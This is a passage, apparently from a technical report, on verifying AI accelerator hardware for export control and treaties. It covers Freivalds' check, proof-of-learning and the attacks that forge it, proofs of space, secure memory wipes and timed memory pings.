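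The timed part now transfers only a few dozen bytes each way. The larger transfer happens afterwards, when delay no longer matters, and a hundred rows come to only 13 megabytes. The verifier computes $Br$ once, then checks each row in about $4N$ operations.

Opening random rows can't be relied on to find a single wrong entry, but a capacity test does not need to find one. If a fraction $f$ of the rows is wrong, $q$ random openings all miss them with probability $(1-f)^q$. With a hundred openings, a prover who skips 5% of the rows goes undetected about 0.6% of the time. One who skips 1% goes undetected about 37% of the time, but is only 1% faster.

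The data have to stay fixed as well. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a protected module that uses a fast but untrusted GPU to do arithmetic for private computations. The module freezes the bytes it has received before any challenge exists, and later uses only those bytes, because a hostile host could otherwise pass the check with one buffer and then substitute another. Freivalds' check is optional in this design, and it is the only algorithm that the functional reference model leaves out.

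Some protocols avoid the second exchange of messages by deriving the challenge from a hash of the prover's output. *Interactive certificate for the verification of Wiedemann's Krylov sequence* (2015) does this for other linear algebra problems, so that outsiders can replay the check. Alpay and Başaran also used this method, and their half-wrong product failed the check with a residual of 0.636.

For a timed challenge this is probably a bad choice. A prover who has skipped 5% of the rows can change one of the fake rows slightly, update the root with a handful of hashes, and see which rows the new root selects. With a hundred openings, he would need about 170 attempts to get a selection that misses every fake row, which takes almost no time. To reduce the chance of success per attempt to one in $2^{60}$, the verifier would have to ask for about 810 rows, or 106 megabytes. The verifier has to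 be online to run the clock anyway, so it may as well choose the rows itself.

### What rounding does to the check

The check described so far relies on exact arithmetic. Accelerators mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. The verifier computes $A(Br)$ by adding the terms in a different order from the one the chip used for $C$, so the two sides of the check will differ in their last digits and a test for exact equality would reject honest provers.

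Verifiers usually accept small differences. Alpay and Başaran ran correct multiplications, recorded the largest residual, and set the tolerance at three times that value. On a Blackwell workstation card, the residual in ordinary 16-bit format (FP16) stayed near 0.0002 for every matrix size up to 16,384, which gave a tolerance of 0.0006. Heating a related consumer card from 45 to 80 °C did not change the residual. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) also sets its tolerance from honest GPU runs.

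A tolerance leaves some room for cheating. In the experiments in *Kernel Contracts*, the check never caught an altered entry that was clearly below the detection threshold and always caught one at 1.5 times the threshold or more. In a capacity test, a prover might save time by calculating less precisely. The Blackwell card multiplied 8-bit floating-point matrices twice as fast as 16-bit ones, at 484 trillion operations a second against 242 trillion. Alpay and Başaran's FP16 tolerance did flag an 8-bit product, which had a residual of 0.0016. But bfloat16 products had residuals about as large as the 8-bit ones, so a tolerance wide enough for bfloat16 might also accept 8-bit products. The verifier should at least fill the matrices with values that an 8-bit format cannot represent.

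Monfared and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem by defining the multiplication over a large prime field, where every result is exact. But matrix units do not perform that kind of arithmetic, so the work would move to other parts of the chip. Matrices of 8-bit integers look like a better compromise. The matrix units handle them directly and add the products in 32 bits. At $N = 32{,}768$ no sum can exceed $2^{15} \times 2^{14} = 2^{29}$, which fits, so the product is exact and the verifier needs no error tolerance. However, such a challenge would test the chip's integer mode, while most AI training uses floating point.

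A verifier that owns a genuine chip of the declared model could more simply compute $C$ on it in advance and compare only the roots. Alpay and Başaran found that two cards of the same model gave bit-identical matrix products at every size and precision they compared. At 70 milliseconds each, one H100 could prepare about a million answers a day. The verifier would need a reference chip for each model, and both sides would have to run exactly the same multiplication code. For a regulator with the manufacturer's cooperation, this method may be easier than Freivalds' check.

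### The matrix puzzle of Monfared and colleagues

Monfared and colleagues built a challenge from these parts to tell whether a GPU is busy when the verifier can trust neither the GPU nor its host computer. They describe the measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. They tested four kinds of task, including one that checks whether data stay in the GPU's own memory.

Their matrix puzzle is modelled on proof of work, in which a prover searches for a rare result that is easy to recognise. It draws on *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) but leaves out that paper's more elaborate cryptography. The GPU hashes a seed to get a pair of random matrices, multiplies them, and hashes the product. If the hash falls below a set threshold, which happens with probability $2^{-d}$, the GPU has a solution. Otherwise it hashes the seed again and tries new matrices, for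 an average of $2^d$ multiplications. The prover returns the winning product $C$ and its position in the sequence, and the verifier regenerates the matrices, confirms the hash and runs Freivalds' check. Since the verifier draws the random vectors for this check only after it has $C$, the prover cannot skip the multiplication. Their estimate of the verifier's work counts only the arithmetic and hashing, and leaves out the transfer of $C$.

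In tests of the puzzle on an H100, with $N = 32{,}768$, 16-bit multiplication, 32-bit addition and five rounds of checking, solving times followed an exponential distribution, as theory predicts for a lottery. Solutions took longer when the H100 was also running a language model, and larger models caused longer delays. The experimenters were looking for this slowdown, but it also means that an honest operator would have to pause other work to meet a tight deadline.

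An exponential distribution is a poor basis for a time limit because its standard deviation equals its average. If the verifier sets the limit at three times a genuine chip's average time, the genuine chip passes about 95% of the time, an impostor with half the speed about 78%, and one with a tenth of the speed about 26%. Monfared and colleagues suggest adding up the times of 20 or more solutions. With 20, the half-speed impostor's chance falls to about 7%, but the test becomes long. If the difficulty setting of 10 in one of their experiments is the exponent $d$, each solution takes about 1,000 multiplications, and 20 solutions would occupy an H100 for over 20 minutes.

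A fixed amount of multiplication would give a much clearer timing signal. In Alpay and Başaran's measurements, the speed of a repeated 16-bit multiplication varied by only about 0.2%. The lottery's work is also easy to share. Ten slower GPUs could try different positions in the sequence at once, because each seed depends only on the previous seed and not on the previous product. Making each pair of matrices depend on the hash of the last product would prevent this.

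Monfared and colleagues rate the puzzle's resistance to outsourcing as medium in a comparison table and "very high" in the text. All the matrix results they report come from the H100 itself, with no other machine answering in its place. They say they have not quantified false positive and false negative rates, and they leave hardware-specific thresholds for future work, so a verifier could not take a time limit from the paper.

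### Repeated squaring

Another of their tasks uses a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a set number of steps in strict sequence and has a result that anyone can check quickly. Let $M$ be the product of two large secret primes and $g$ a number derived from the seed. The prover computes

$$y = g^{2^T} \bmod M$$

by squaring $g$, squaring the result, and so on $T$ times. Anyone who knows the primes can shorten the exponent and finish almost at once, but nobody knows a general shortcut without them.

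To show that $y$ is right, the prover derives a prime $q$ from a hash of the inputs and the result, and sends $\pi = g^{\lfloor 2^T/q \rfloor} \bmod M$. The verifier works out the remainder $s = 2^T \bmod q$, which takes little effort, and accepts if

$$\pi^q g^s \equiv y \pmod M.$$

This holds for a correct $y$ because $q\lfloor 2^T/q \rfloor + s = 2^T$.

Monfared and colleagues ran 256 of these chains side by side on an NVIDIA T4, a much smaller data-centre card than the H100, and took 100 measurements at each of several values of $T$. The times were tightly clustered and grew almost in proportion to $T$. They also ran chains of $2^{20}$ squarings alongside language models, which slowed them down. The paper's text gives 256 chains for that experiment, but the chart caption gives 128.

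The timing is far more predictable than in the lottery, but the task is poorly suited to testing whether an accelerator is present. Delay functions are designed to give parallel hardware no advantage, and an accelerator is mostly parallel hardware. A single chain measures single-thread speed, where an ordinary processor core would probably beat a GPU. Running hundreds of chains at once gives a highly parallel chip some advantage again, but only in large-integer arithmetic, which does not use the matrix units.

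### Cryptographic proofs of computation

The verifier could also ask for a succinct proof, a short message that lets anyone check that a long computation was correct without repeating it. For the matrix challenge, a proof could show that the committed $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$. It would be much smaller than the opened rows it replaces, and it would cover the whole product instead of a sample. Other parties, such as a second government, could check it without having taken part in the challenge. Some proof systems can also hide the matrices, but that is of no use when the matrices come from a public nonce.

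Making the proof has historically taken far longer than the computation. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) reports that a GPU took about 500 times as long to multiply two 256 × 256 matrices and prove the result as an ordinary program took to multiply them. The paper suggests that the slowdown might be below 50 times for larger matrices, compared with multiplication in the same modular arithmetic. At 500 and 50 times, a 70-millisecond multiplication would take 35 seconds and 3.5 seconds with its proof. If the proof had to be made within the time limit, it would take up nearly all of the time the verifier measures.

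In 2013 Justin Thaler published a protocol for proving the product of two $N \times N$ matrices in which the prover's extra work, after computing the product, grows only with $N^2$. *FIAT* (2022), a system for auditing data transfers, multiplies the matrices outside the proof and proves only Freivalds' check, after converting the floating-point values to whole numbers. But at $N = 32{,}768$, even one round of the check contains about 3 billion multiplications to prove, and the prover also has to commit to the product's billion entries in a form that the proof system can use. All of this would have to take less than 70 milliseconds to fit within a limit of twice the multiplication time.

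The proof does not have to be finished before the deadline, because the prover can return the root of $C$ in time and produce the proof afterwards. The proving time is then limited only by how long the verifier may keep the accelerator from its normal work. Against a prover who is trying to save time, the proof adds little assurance beyond a hundred opened rows. It also does not show when the computation happened or on what hardware, so the verifier would still have to rely on timing the response.

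## Real training and inference work used as proof

An accelerator in a data centre already spends much of its time multiplying matrices for customers. If a verifier could accept that work as evidence, the operator would not have to interrupt it to multiply random matrices.

Using real work as proof saves more time when the challenge it replaces is longer. A 70-millisecond multiplication every minute would use about 0.1% of an H100's time, which hardly justifies a more complicated scheme. A 20-minute lottery every day would use 1.4%. Ordinary work could also provide evidence throughout the day, whereas a brief test covers only the moment when it runs.

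### Proof-of-learning

The best-known method began as a way to settle who had trained a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Proof-of-Learning* to help owners whose models had been stolen and customers who spread their training over machines they don't trust.

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. At step $t$ the computer takes a batch of examples $B_t$ and computes the gradient, which shows how the error changes with each weight. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

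$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t, B_t),$$

where $L$ measures the error and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Proof-of-learning leaves this procedure alone and keeps a log of it:

1. The prover trains as usual and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every $k$ steps.
2. He also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
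3. He encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes the signature with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy the log and claim to have been first.
4. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look like a random draw from the distribution the prover claims. A prover who started from an existing model has to supply a log for that model too.
5. For each epoch, which is one pass through the training data, the verifier picks the $Q$ intervals in which the weights moved furthest.
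6. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval, repeats the $k$ steps with the recorded batches, and accepts if the result is within a distance $\delta$ of the next checkpoint.

The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because GPUs do not repeat a long training run exactly. Jia and colleagues reran a 200-epoch training run on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with the same starting weights and batches. The second model ended up 96% as far from the first as an independently trained model would. When they repeated the run one step at a time, restarting each step from the logged weights, the error was about 0.1%. Software settings that remove some of the randomness cut the gap for the full run to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

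The verifier checks the largest steps to catch one particular forgery. A cheat could take a stolen model, train an unrelated one for a few steps, and join the two logs. Only one step in the combined log would be false, so a verifier who reran one random step from each 390-step epoch would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. But the false step is far larger than any genuine one, so a verifier who starts with the largest finds it immediately.

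The operator's main burden is storage. A 200-epoch run of this kind has 78,000 steps, so saving a checkpoint every 100 steps produces 780 checkpoints. For a language model with 70 billion weights in a 16-bit format, these would fill about 109 terabytes. The verifier also needs a lot of computation, because repeating one 100-step interval per epoch takes about a quarter of the computation of the whole training run. Freivalds' check takes only a tiny fraction of the computation it checks.

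Jia and colleagues argued that running gradient descent backwards from the final weights would take at least as much computation as training. They could not prove this and presented it as a conjecture.

### Forged training logs

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged logs that passed verification. Their forger has the final weights and some suitable training data but has not trained the model. The forger draws starting weights from the right distribution, arranges them to lie as close as possible to the final ones, and fills the gap with invented checkpoints, each within the tolerance $\delta$ of the next. The forger then makes imperceptible changes to real images until their gradient is nearly zero. When the verifier trains on these images, the weights hardly move, so the result is still within $\delta$ of the next checkpoint.

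By their count, each forged step takes 31 gradient computations, so a forgery with fewer than about 2,500 steps takes less computation than the 78,000-step training run. On CIFAR-10, a little over 1,000 steps were enough. The method also worked on CIFAR-100, which has more image classes, and on ten classes from the larger ImageNet collection.

Their most worrying result for checking accelerators is that even the weakest of the four GPUs they tested, a Tesla T4, forged a log in less time than the strongest, a V100, took to train honestly. A verifier who timed how long such a log took to produce could therefore mistake a weak chip for a much stronger one.

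Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included all the designers of proof-of-learning, disputed part of this in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that Zhang and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-100 relied on checkpoints 100 steps apart and a tolerance of 10%, and that it failed when they made both ten times smaller. The verifier sets these values, so they considered the attack easy to stop. But they agreed that proof-of-learning was insecure, and they produced a forgery that takes less computation and does not depend on the settings.

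The new forger logs a learning rate close to zero. Each step multiplies the gradient by this rate, so the weights barely move whatever the data, and the images can be random noise. He only has to interpolate between the starting and final weights, which takes less computation per checkpoint than running the model once, while a hundred honest training steps take as much as about 300 runs. This forgery passed even when the verifier repeated every interval in the log.

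Their second attack exploits the verifier's rule of checking the intervals where the weights change most. In each epoch, the forger trains properly for $Q$ intervals, at a learning rate high enough to make their weight changes the largest, and interpolates the rest. With $Q = 5$, the verifier chose the genuine intervals every time. Jia and colleagues had anticipated this attack in 2021 and suggested adding some random checks.

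### Repairs since 2021

Fang and colleagues proposed a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the move. Let $g$ be the change in the weights according to the log and $g'$ the change that the verifier gets by repeating the steps. The verifier accepts only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \min(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert).$$

With a learning rate near zero, $g'$ and the tolerance are both almost zero but the logged change $g$ is not, so the check fails. Setting $\alpha = 1$ stopped every attack known at the time. Proving that it would also stop future attacks would have required a better theory of how training behaves.

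They also recommended that the prover commit to all the data in advance, so that he cannot make up batches after learning which intervals the verifier will check. Zhang and colleagues considered succinct cryptographic proofs of the whole training run, which would be secure but add what they called an overwhelming overhead.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version of proof-of-learning as future work. *SciCheck* (2026) adapts the method to scientific research. The researcher commits to each epoch's checkpoints with a single root hash and keeps only the segments later drawn for checking, which limits storage to one epoch's checkpoints. Every submission first goes through a statistical test that needs no checkpoints.

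### Useful work in a lottery

Blockchains have a similar problem with waste, because the computation that secures Bitcoin has no other use. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, by Ilan Komargodski, Itamar Schen and Omri Weinstein, describes a lottery that runs on matrix multiplications the prover needs anyway. The matrix puzzle of Monfared and colleagues is a simplified version of this lottery without the useful output.

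Letting the prover choose the matrices $A$ and $B$ creates an opening for cheats, who could choose matrices full of zeros. The protocol therefore hashes $A$ and $B$ together with a fresh seed to get two noise matrices, $E$ and $F$, and the prover computes

$$(A+E)(B+F) = AB + AF + E(B+F).$$

An honest prover then has to subtract the last two terms to recover $AB$. If the noise were completely random, computing those terms would take two more full multiplications. A cheating prover with no use for $AB$ could skip them and get three lottery tickets with the computation an honest prover needs for one.

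To avoid this, the protocol builds each noise matrix from a tall matrix with only $r$ columns and a wide one with only $r$ rows. Multiplying by such a matrix takes on the order of $N^2 r$ operations instead of $N^3$. For $N = 32{,}768$ and $r = 64$, making and removing the noise would add about 1.2% to the arithmetic, excluding hashing. But a cheating prover who sets $A$ and $B$ to zero only has to compute $EF$, which also takes on the order of $N^2 r$ operations. The protocol prevents this by drawing the lottery ticket from the intermediate results of a block-by-block multiplication instead of the final product, so the prover has to follow the prescribed steps.

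Komargodski and his co-authors show that the extra time needed to produce the proof becomes negligible, relative to ordinary multiplication, as the matrices grow. They conjecture that nobody can gain a significant advantage by cheating, which depends on how hard it is to solve batches of certain random linear equations.

*SEDULity* (2025), a proof-of-learning scheme for blockchains, suggests that other kinds of work would also serve as proof if the designer can insert pseudo-randomness into the solution process. It also notes that downloading the matrices may take longer than multiplying them. A verifier who supplied useful matrices would face the same delay as one who demanded the whole product, so the challenge has to use the operator's own matrices, already on the chip.

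### Checking inference by running it again

Inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, is simpler to check than training because the weights stay fixed. A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, using random numbers to choose each one from a list of likely candidates. If the operator records the prompt, the output and the random seed, a verifier with the same model can test whether the model would have chosen the same tokens. Because the verifier already has the whole output, it can process all the tokens together, which takes much less time than generating them one by one.

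Small numerical differences can tip the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, so an honest answer may not match a recomputation exactly. Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025), in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks*, concluded that exact recomputation fails across machines in a network where strangers supply the GPUs. They turned to looser evidence, such as similarity in meaning between two outputs and profiles of GPU behavior during the job. They developed two schemes, one relying on a trusted machine and the other on consensus among machines, and both give only a probable answer. Running every job on two machines doubles the computation, and using three triples it, though a verifier could reduce this by checking only a sample of jobs. Similarity in meaning is weak evidence of capacity, since a smaller model on a cheaper chip might give a similar answer.

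Recording all the traffic in and out of a site adds evidence of where and when work was done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything passing through the cables between a data centre and the outside world. Both sides can timestamp the hashes. An auditor can later demand the original data for some of them, and a separate, secure cluster would replay the computation to check whether the outputs match. The paper leaves the replay to others and cites 2025 work on how non-deterministic outputs make some cheating possible.

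Because the tap is at the site, its hashes show what data entered and left that building and when. This works only if inspectors ensure that no other cable or radio link bypasses it, so it suits a treaty with monitored facilities better than an export-control agency checking resellers abroad. The device also evens out the timing of packets to remove hidden signals, which would presumably make any timed challenge sent through it less precise.

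### What a nonce and a deadline would have to add

Without a tap of this kind, even a perfect record does not show where the work was done. A smuggler could train a model on diverted chips in Shenzhen, copy the log to the declared site in Kuala Lumpur, and have the decoy there sign it. The training would be genuine, the signature would be valid, and every step a verifier repeated would match the log. Such a record is good enough for a blockchain, which rewards the work whoever does it, but it is worthless for export control, which depends on where the chips are.

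A timestamp on the log shows only that the work was finished by a certain date. If the work also depends on a nonce, it cannot have started before the verifier sent the nonce. In a live version of proof-of-learning, the prover would first commit to its current weights, data and settings. The nonce would then determine the order of the next $k$ batches, and the prover would have to return a hash of the new weights before a deadline.

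This would defeat forgers who invent the data afterward, but the prover could still commit to an easy task. With a learning rate near zero or a network whose weights are mostly zero, training would barely change the weights, so the prover could return the old ones without training. The verifier would have to require normal settings and check that the model performs well, or add noise as the matrix lottery does.

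The tolerance is a harder problem. Under the repaired rule with $\alpha = 1$, a prover who stops just over halfway through the interval would pass. If all the steps point the same way, the change he skipped is smaller than the change he made. The same holds on average if the steps point in unrelated directions. With $\alpha = 0.1$ he would have to complete at least 91% of the steps, but hardware noise might then cause honest provers to fail.

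Inference suits a live test better than training does, because the verifier can pose as a customer, include random text in the prompt, and time the reply. The right time limit is hard to set, though. Operators often have a small model guess several tokens ahead and a large model check them all at once, so the speed depends on how predictable the text is. Speed also depends on how many other customers the chip is serving. Engineers constantly make real workloads faster, so the limit would need repeated measurement, whereas a fixed multiplication needs measuring only once for each model of chip.

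Even with a well-chosen deadline, an impostor could relay the work to a distant accelerator. The model's weights may fill an accelerator's memory, but the impostor can copy them to the distant accelerator beforehand, so only the prompt and the reply have to travel. Large training jobs also run on many chips at once, so their logs describe the whole cluster rather than each chip. If one chip in a thousand were a decoy, the other 999 could do its share of the work, and the job would finish about 0.1% later.

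## Tests that fill or stream the accelerator's memory

The matrix multiplication in the earlier examples uses less than 9 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. A chip whose remaining memory had failed could still pass the test, and so could a cheaper chip with fast matrix units and little memory. Large language models need the memory as much as the arithmetic, so a verifier checking for a whole accelerator has to test the high-bandwidth memory too.

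A test can fill the memory to check its capacity, or make the chip read from it at full speed to check its bandwidth. Cryptographers built the available tools for other purposes, such as slowing down password guessing and finding a less wasteful basis for digital currencies. All of these tools force a prover to use memory, but a correct answer shows something different for each one.

| Tool | What the prover does | What a correct answer shows |
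|---|---|---|
| Memory-hard function | Evaluates a function that is very expensive without a large working memory | The prover had the memory during the computation, or did much more computing instead |
| Bandwidth-hard function | Evaluates a function that forces heavy traffic between processor and memory | The prover moved at least a certain amount of data, unless it had a very large cache |
| Proof of space | Stores a large file and answers questions about random parts of it | The prover had most of the file when the questions came, or rebuilt it |
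| Proof of spacetime | Answers such questions over a period | The prover kept the file throughout, or paid to rebuild it |
| Proof of secure erasure | Fills its memory with data that the verifier chose | The prover has at least that much memory, and if it has no more, nothing else is left in it |

### Functions that cost memory

Someone who steals a website's database of hashed passwords can try billions of guesses on specialised chips, while the website only has to compute one hash per login. A memory-hard function requires a large block of memory for every guess, and custom hardware cannot reduce that requirement. *Practical Graphs for Optimal Side-Channel Resistant Memory-Hard Functions* (Alwen, Blocki and Harsha, 2017) defines such a function as one that takes time and memory proportional to a parameter $n$ when computed step by step, and that still requires a large product of chip area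 and time when evaluated in bulk on parallel hardware.

The best-known early example is scrypt. In simplified form, it fills a table with a chain of hashes,

$$V_0 = H(x), \qquad V_i = H(V_{i-1}),$$

until it has $n$ entries. It then sets $X = H(V_{n-1})$ and repeats the following step $n$ times:

$$j = X \bmod n, \qquad X \leftarrow H(X \oplus V_j),$$

where $\oplus$ combines two values bit by bit. Each step reads a position that depends on the result of the step before, so the prover can't tell which entries it will need. It could save memory by keeping only every tenth entry and recomputing the others from the nearest one it kept. That takes an average of 4.5 extra hashes per read, so the second phase does 5.5 times as much hashing.

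Argon2, a newer design, won an open competition for password hashing. *Data-Independent Memory Hard Functions* (Blocki, Harsha and colleagues, 2019) lists the Argon2i variant as vulnerable to "depth-reducing attacks". Argon2i reads memory in an order that does not depend on the password, so an attacker who knows the order can keep a few well-chosen entries that break the long chains of dependencies into short ones, and recompute the rest in parallel. The Argon2id variant is the better choice for a challenge because it uses such an order only for the first half of its first pass.

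An accelerator test needs a task on which the accelerator beats an ordinary computer by a wide margin. Password functions such as Argon2 are designed to let ordinary computers keep up with special hardware, so a single chain of Argon2 would be a poor test. Argon2 works in one-kilobyte blocks, and the address of the next block usually depends on the current one. If each fetch takes an accelerator about 300 nanoseconds, the chain moves about 3 gigabytes a second, a thousandth of what an H100's memory can deliver. Ordinary server memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, so a desktop computer might well finish first. The accelerator pulls ahead only when the test runs roughly a thousand chains at once.

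Timed tests therefore depend on how much data has to move. A function is bandwidth-hard if nobody can evaluate it with a modest cache without moving a lot of data to and from main memory. The idea came from concern about energy. Fetching data from outside a chip takes about as much energy for a custom chip as for a general-purpose one, so heavy memory traffic limits how much a custom chip can save. For a verifier with a clock, the traffic matters because it sets a minimum time. If a task forces $D$ bytes across a connection with bandwidth $B$, it takes at least

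$$t = \frac{D}{B}.$$

For an H100, that minimum is about 50 times as long over PCIe as it is from the chip's own memory.

Ren and Devadas (2017), in *Bandwidth Hard Functions for ASIC Resistance*, found that scrypt and two other functions are bandwidth-hard with suitable parameters. They also found that a function can need a lot of memory without being bandwidth-hard, so a designer cannot assume that such a function will keep the memory connection busy. Their counterexample is built from butterfly graphs, the wiring pattern of the fast Fourier transform, which programmers have long computed in blocks that fit in a cache.

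Memory-hard functions also have no equivalent of Freivalds' check, so the verifier has to compute the function too, using as much memory as the prover. Checking thousands of accelerators therefore takes a lot of hardware.

### A proof of space, step by step

In *Proofs of Space* (2015), Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues proposed a test in which the prover must dedicate storage and the verifier does very little work. One of their examples is a free email service that deters spammers by asking users to set aside 100 gigabytes of disk for each address they register.

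The simplest approach would be to send the prover a 100-gigabyte random file and later ask for pieces of it, but that is a lot of data to send. Another idea is to have the prover store a lookup table for the inverse of a scrambling function, so that it can quickly find which input gives a certain output. This fails because known shortcuts remove the need to store the whole table. For a table with a billion entries, a cheater could keep about 33,000 values and find any answer in about 33,000 steps.

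Their own scheme uses a graph, a network of nodes with one-way links and no loops. It works as follows:

1. The verifier sends an identifier, and both sides agree on a graph with $N$ nodes and a hash function $H$.
2. The prover computes a label for every node $v$ by hashing the node's number with the labels of the nodes $p_1, \dots, p_k$ that link to it:

$$w(v) = H(v, w(p_1), \dots, w(p_k)).$$

3. The prover hashes the labels together in pairs, as in the matrix challenge, and sends the verifier the root.
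4. The verifier picks some nodes at random. For each one the prover opens its label and the labels of the nodes that link to it, and the verifier recomputes the hash.
5. At any later time, the verifier picks new random nodes, and the prover opens their labels.

The fourth step catches a prover who committed to junk data. As with the matrix rows, a cheating prover could probably fake a small fraction of the labels, but would save only that fraction of the storage. Every hash includes the identifier, so labels stored under one identity are useless under another.

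If the labels and intermediate hashes were 32 bytes each and filled an H100's 80 gigabytes, there would be about 1.25 billion labels. Opening one would take about 31 hashes, or a kilobyte, so a hundred openings would take roughly 100 kilobytes. The verifier needs to keep only the root.

The choice of graph determines how many labels a cheating prover can delete. If every node depended only on the one before it, a prover could keep every thousandth label and recompute any other with at most 999 hashes, which would take well under a millisecond. Dziembowski and colleagues analyse better graphs with a pebble game. A pebble on a node means that the prover has its label in memory, and the player may place one only when all the nodes that link to it already have pebbles. The aim is to find how many pebbles and moves it takes to reach a random node.

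Dziembowski and colleagues give two constructions. In the first, a cheat needs storage proportional to $N/\log N$ no matter how long he computes, but that might be only a thirtieth of the full amount. In the second, he must either store an amount proportional to $N$ or do work proportional to $N$ for every test. The theorems do not specify the constants, so they do not give a deadline in seconds. The proofs also assume that whatever a cheat stores is equivalent to a list of complete labels. The researchers admit that this is not always true and leave a proof without the assumption to future work.

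### Rebuilding the data on demand

The prover computes the data that fills its memory from a short message, so it can always delete the data, keep the message, and recompute the data when the verifier asks a question. No choice of graph prevents this. A proof of space can only make the recomputation too slow to meet the deadline.

Accelerators can rebuild data unusually quickly. The first of the two constructions takes about $4N$ hashes to set up, or 5 billion for an H100's memory, and graphics processors can compute billions of short hashes a second when the hashes are independent. A plain pseudo-random sequence is even easier to rebuild. An accelerator that generated one at a terabyte a second would refill 60 gigabytes in 60 milliseconds, which is less than some internet round trips. A test of this kind could not distinguish a full memory from an empty one if the processor could regenerate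 the data that fast.

To stop the prover from compressing or rebuilding the data, the verifier can generate it from a secret key and send all of it. The data looks random to the prover, and the verifier needs to keep only the key to recompute any part later. The drawback is the large transfer. Filling one H100 takes under two seconds over a 50-gigabyte-per-second port but more than ten minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. Filling all 100,000 GPUs in NVIDIA's monitoring service would require sending 8 petabytes.

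The alternative is data that the prover generates slowly and can't generate any faster the next time. Tal Moran and Ilan Orlov used such data in 2019 when they introduced proofs of spacetime, which aim to show that a prover stored data over a period. A proof of space covers only the moments when the verifier checks. Between checks, a cheating prover can use the storage for something else if rebuilding the data takes little computation. Moran and Orlov accept that a prover might rebuild the data each time, but they make rebuilding take enough computation that a rational prover prefers to keep the data. They can increase that computation without requiring more storage.

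On an accelerator, the same reasoning means comparing the value of the memory with the value of the chip's time. If the data take 20 seconds to rebuild and a question comes every minute, a cheat can use the memory for other work for up to 40 seconds of each minute but spends a third of the chip's time rebuilding. An export-control agency may not care whether the memory stays full, since it only needs to know that the memory exists. But requiring the data to stay in place would burden a smuggler who answered with a diverted accelerator, because he couldn't use that part of its memory for his own work.

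### Erasing everything at once

Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed proofs of secure erasure in 2010, to show that a small device had wiped its memory. As Dziembowski and colleagues describe it, the verifier sends a random file as large as the memory, and the device returns a hash of it. Part of the hash's input, such as a key, has to arrive last, or the device could hash the data as they came in without storing them. A later scheme needed very little communication, but its computation grew with the square of the memory size, so a memory of a billion labels would take about $10^{18}$ steps.

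Researchers interested in AI treaties have revived the idea of filling a machine's memory with known random data, because a machine that has just done this can't be hiding a secret model there. The engineering company Amodo Design tried it on a server with H200 GPUs, the successor to the H100. According to samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, streaming 500 terabytes of random data into a full rack would take two to three hours even at 400 gigabits a second. The team therefore had the machine generate the data itself, using a graph similar to the one in a proof of space.

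Its security condition is simple. Let $q$ be the number of hashes a cheat can compute before the timeout, and $\gamma$ the smallest number that would rebuild a missing label. The test is sound if

$$q < \gamma.$$

The server's processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so $q$ was 40,900 with a timeout of one millisecond. The team's graphs require $\gamma$ to be a power of two, and the team chose 65,536. That allows for hashing 1.6 times as fast as the measured speed, and a cheat with faster hashing hardware could exceed it. However, samdorey considers a millisecond generous for equipment in the same building.

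Such graphs are slow to build, because many labels are too easy to recompute and the prover has to throw them away. One graph covering 130 gibibytes would need 9.1 trillion hashes to produce 4.4 billion usable labels, which would take 61 hours. Splitting the memory into many small graphs cut the estimate to 43 minutes for the processors and GPUs in a tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system, scaled up from the H200 measurements. Filling the tray's solid-state drives as well could take more than 24 hours. All the memory has to be full at once, because otherwise a cheating prover could move hidden data from one part to another.

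A more distant verifier would need a longer timeout. At 100 milliseconds, $q$ rises to 4.09 million and $\gamma$ has to be at least $2^{22}$, which nearly doubles the number of hashes per label under the scaling rule in samdorey's post. The longer timeout would also give the machine time to fetch labels from another city.

A wipe has a different weakness when the verifier is looking for a decoy. The verifier asks for one small label per question, which ordinary server memory can supply as easily as high-bandwidth memory. A fast solid-state drive probably could too, since the quickest ones respond in less than 6 microseconds and the timeout is a millisecond. A decoy with enough cheap storage and time to fill it could therefore pass. The wipe tests capacity, so the verifier also has to test how fast the memory can be read to find out whether it is an accelerator's.

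### Pinging memory inside a data centre

Several recent designs for checking AI computing propose asking a machine short, timed questions about what is in its memory. The most detailed is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The system is designed for rival governments that have agreed to limit AI development. Its main evidence comes from devices that record network traffic, and the timed questions, or memory pings, are optional.

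A ping can request part of the data that the operator claims to hold, such as a model's weights. If the reply comes as quickly as local memory allows, the data are probably stored there. If the memory has been filled with incompressible noise, pings can also show that no free memory remains. The operator might evade these tests by storing the data elsewhere, recomputing the data when asked, handing the computation to another machine, or disabling the checker.

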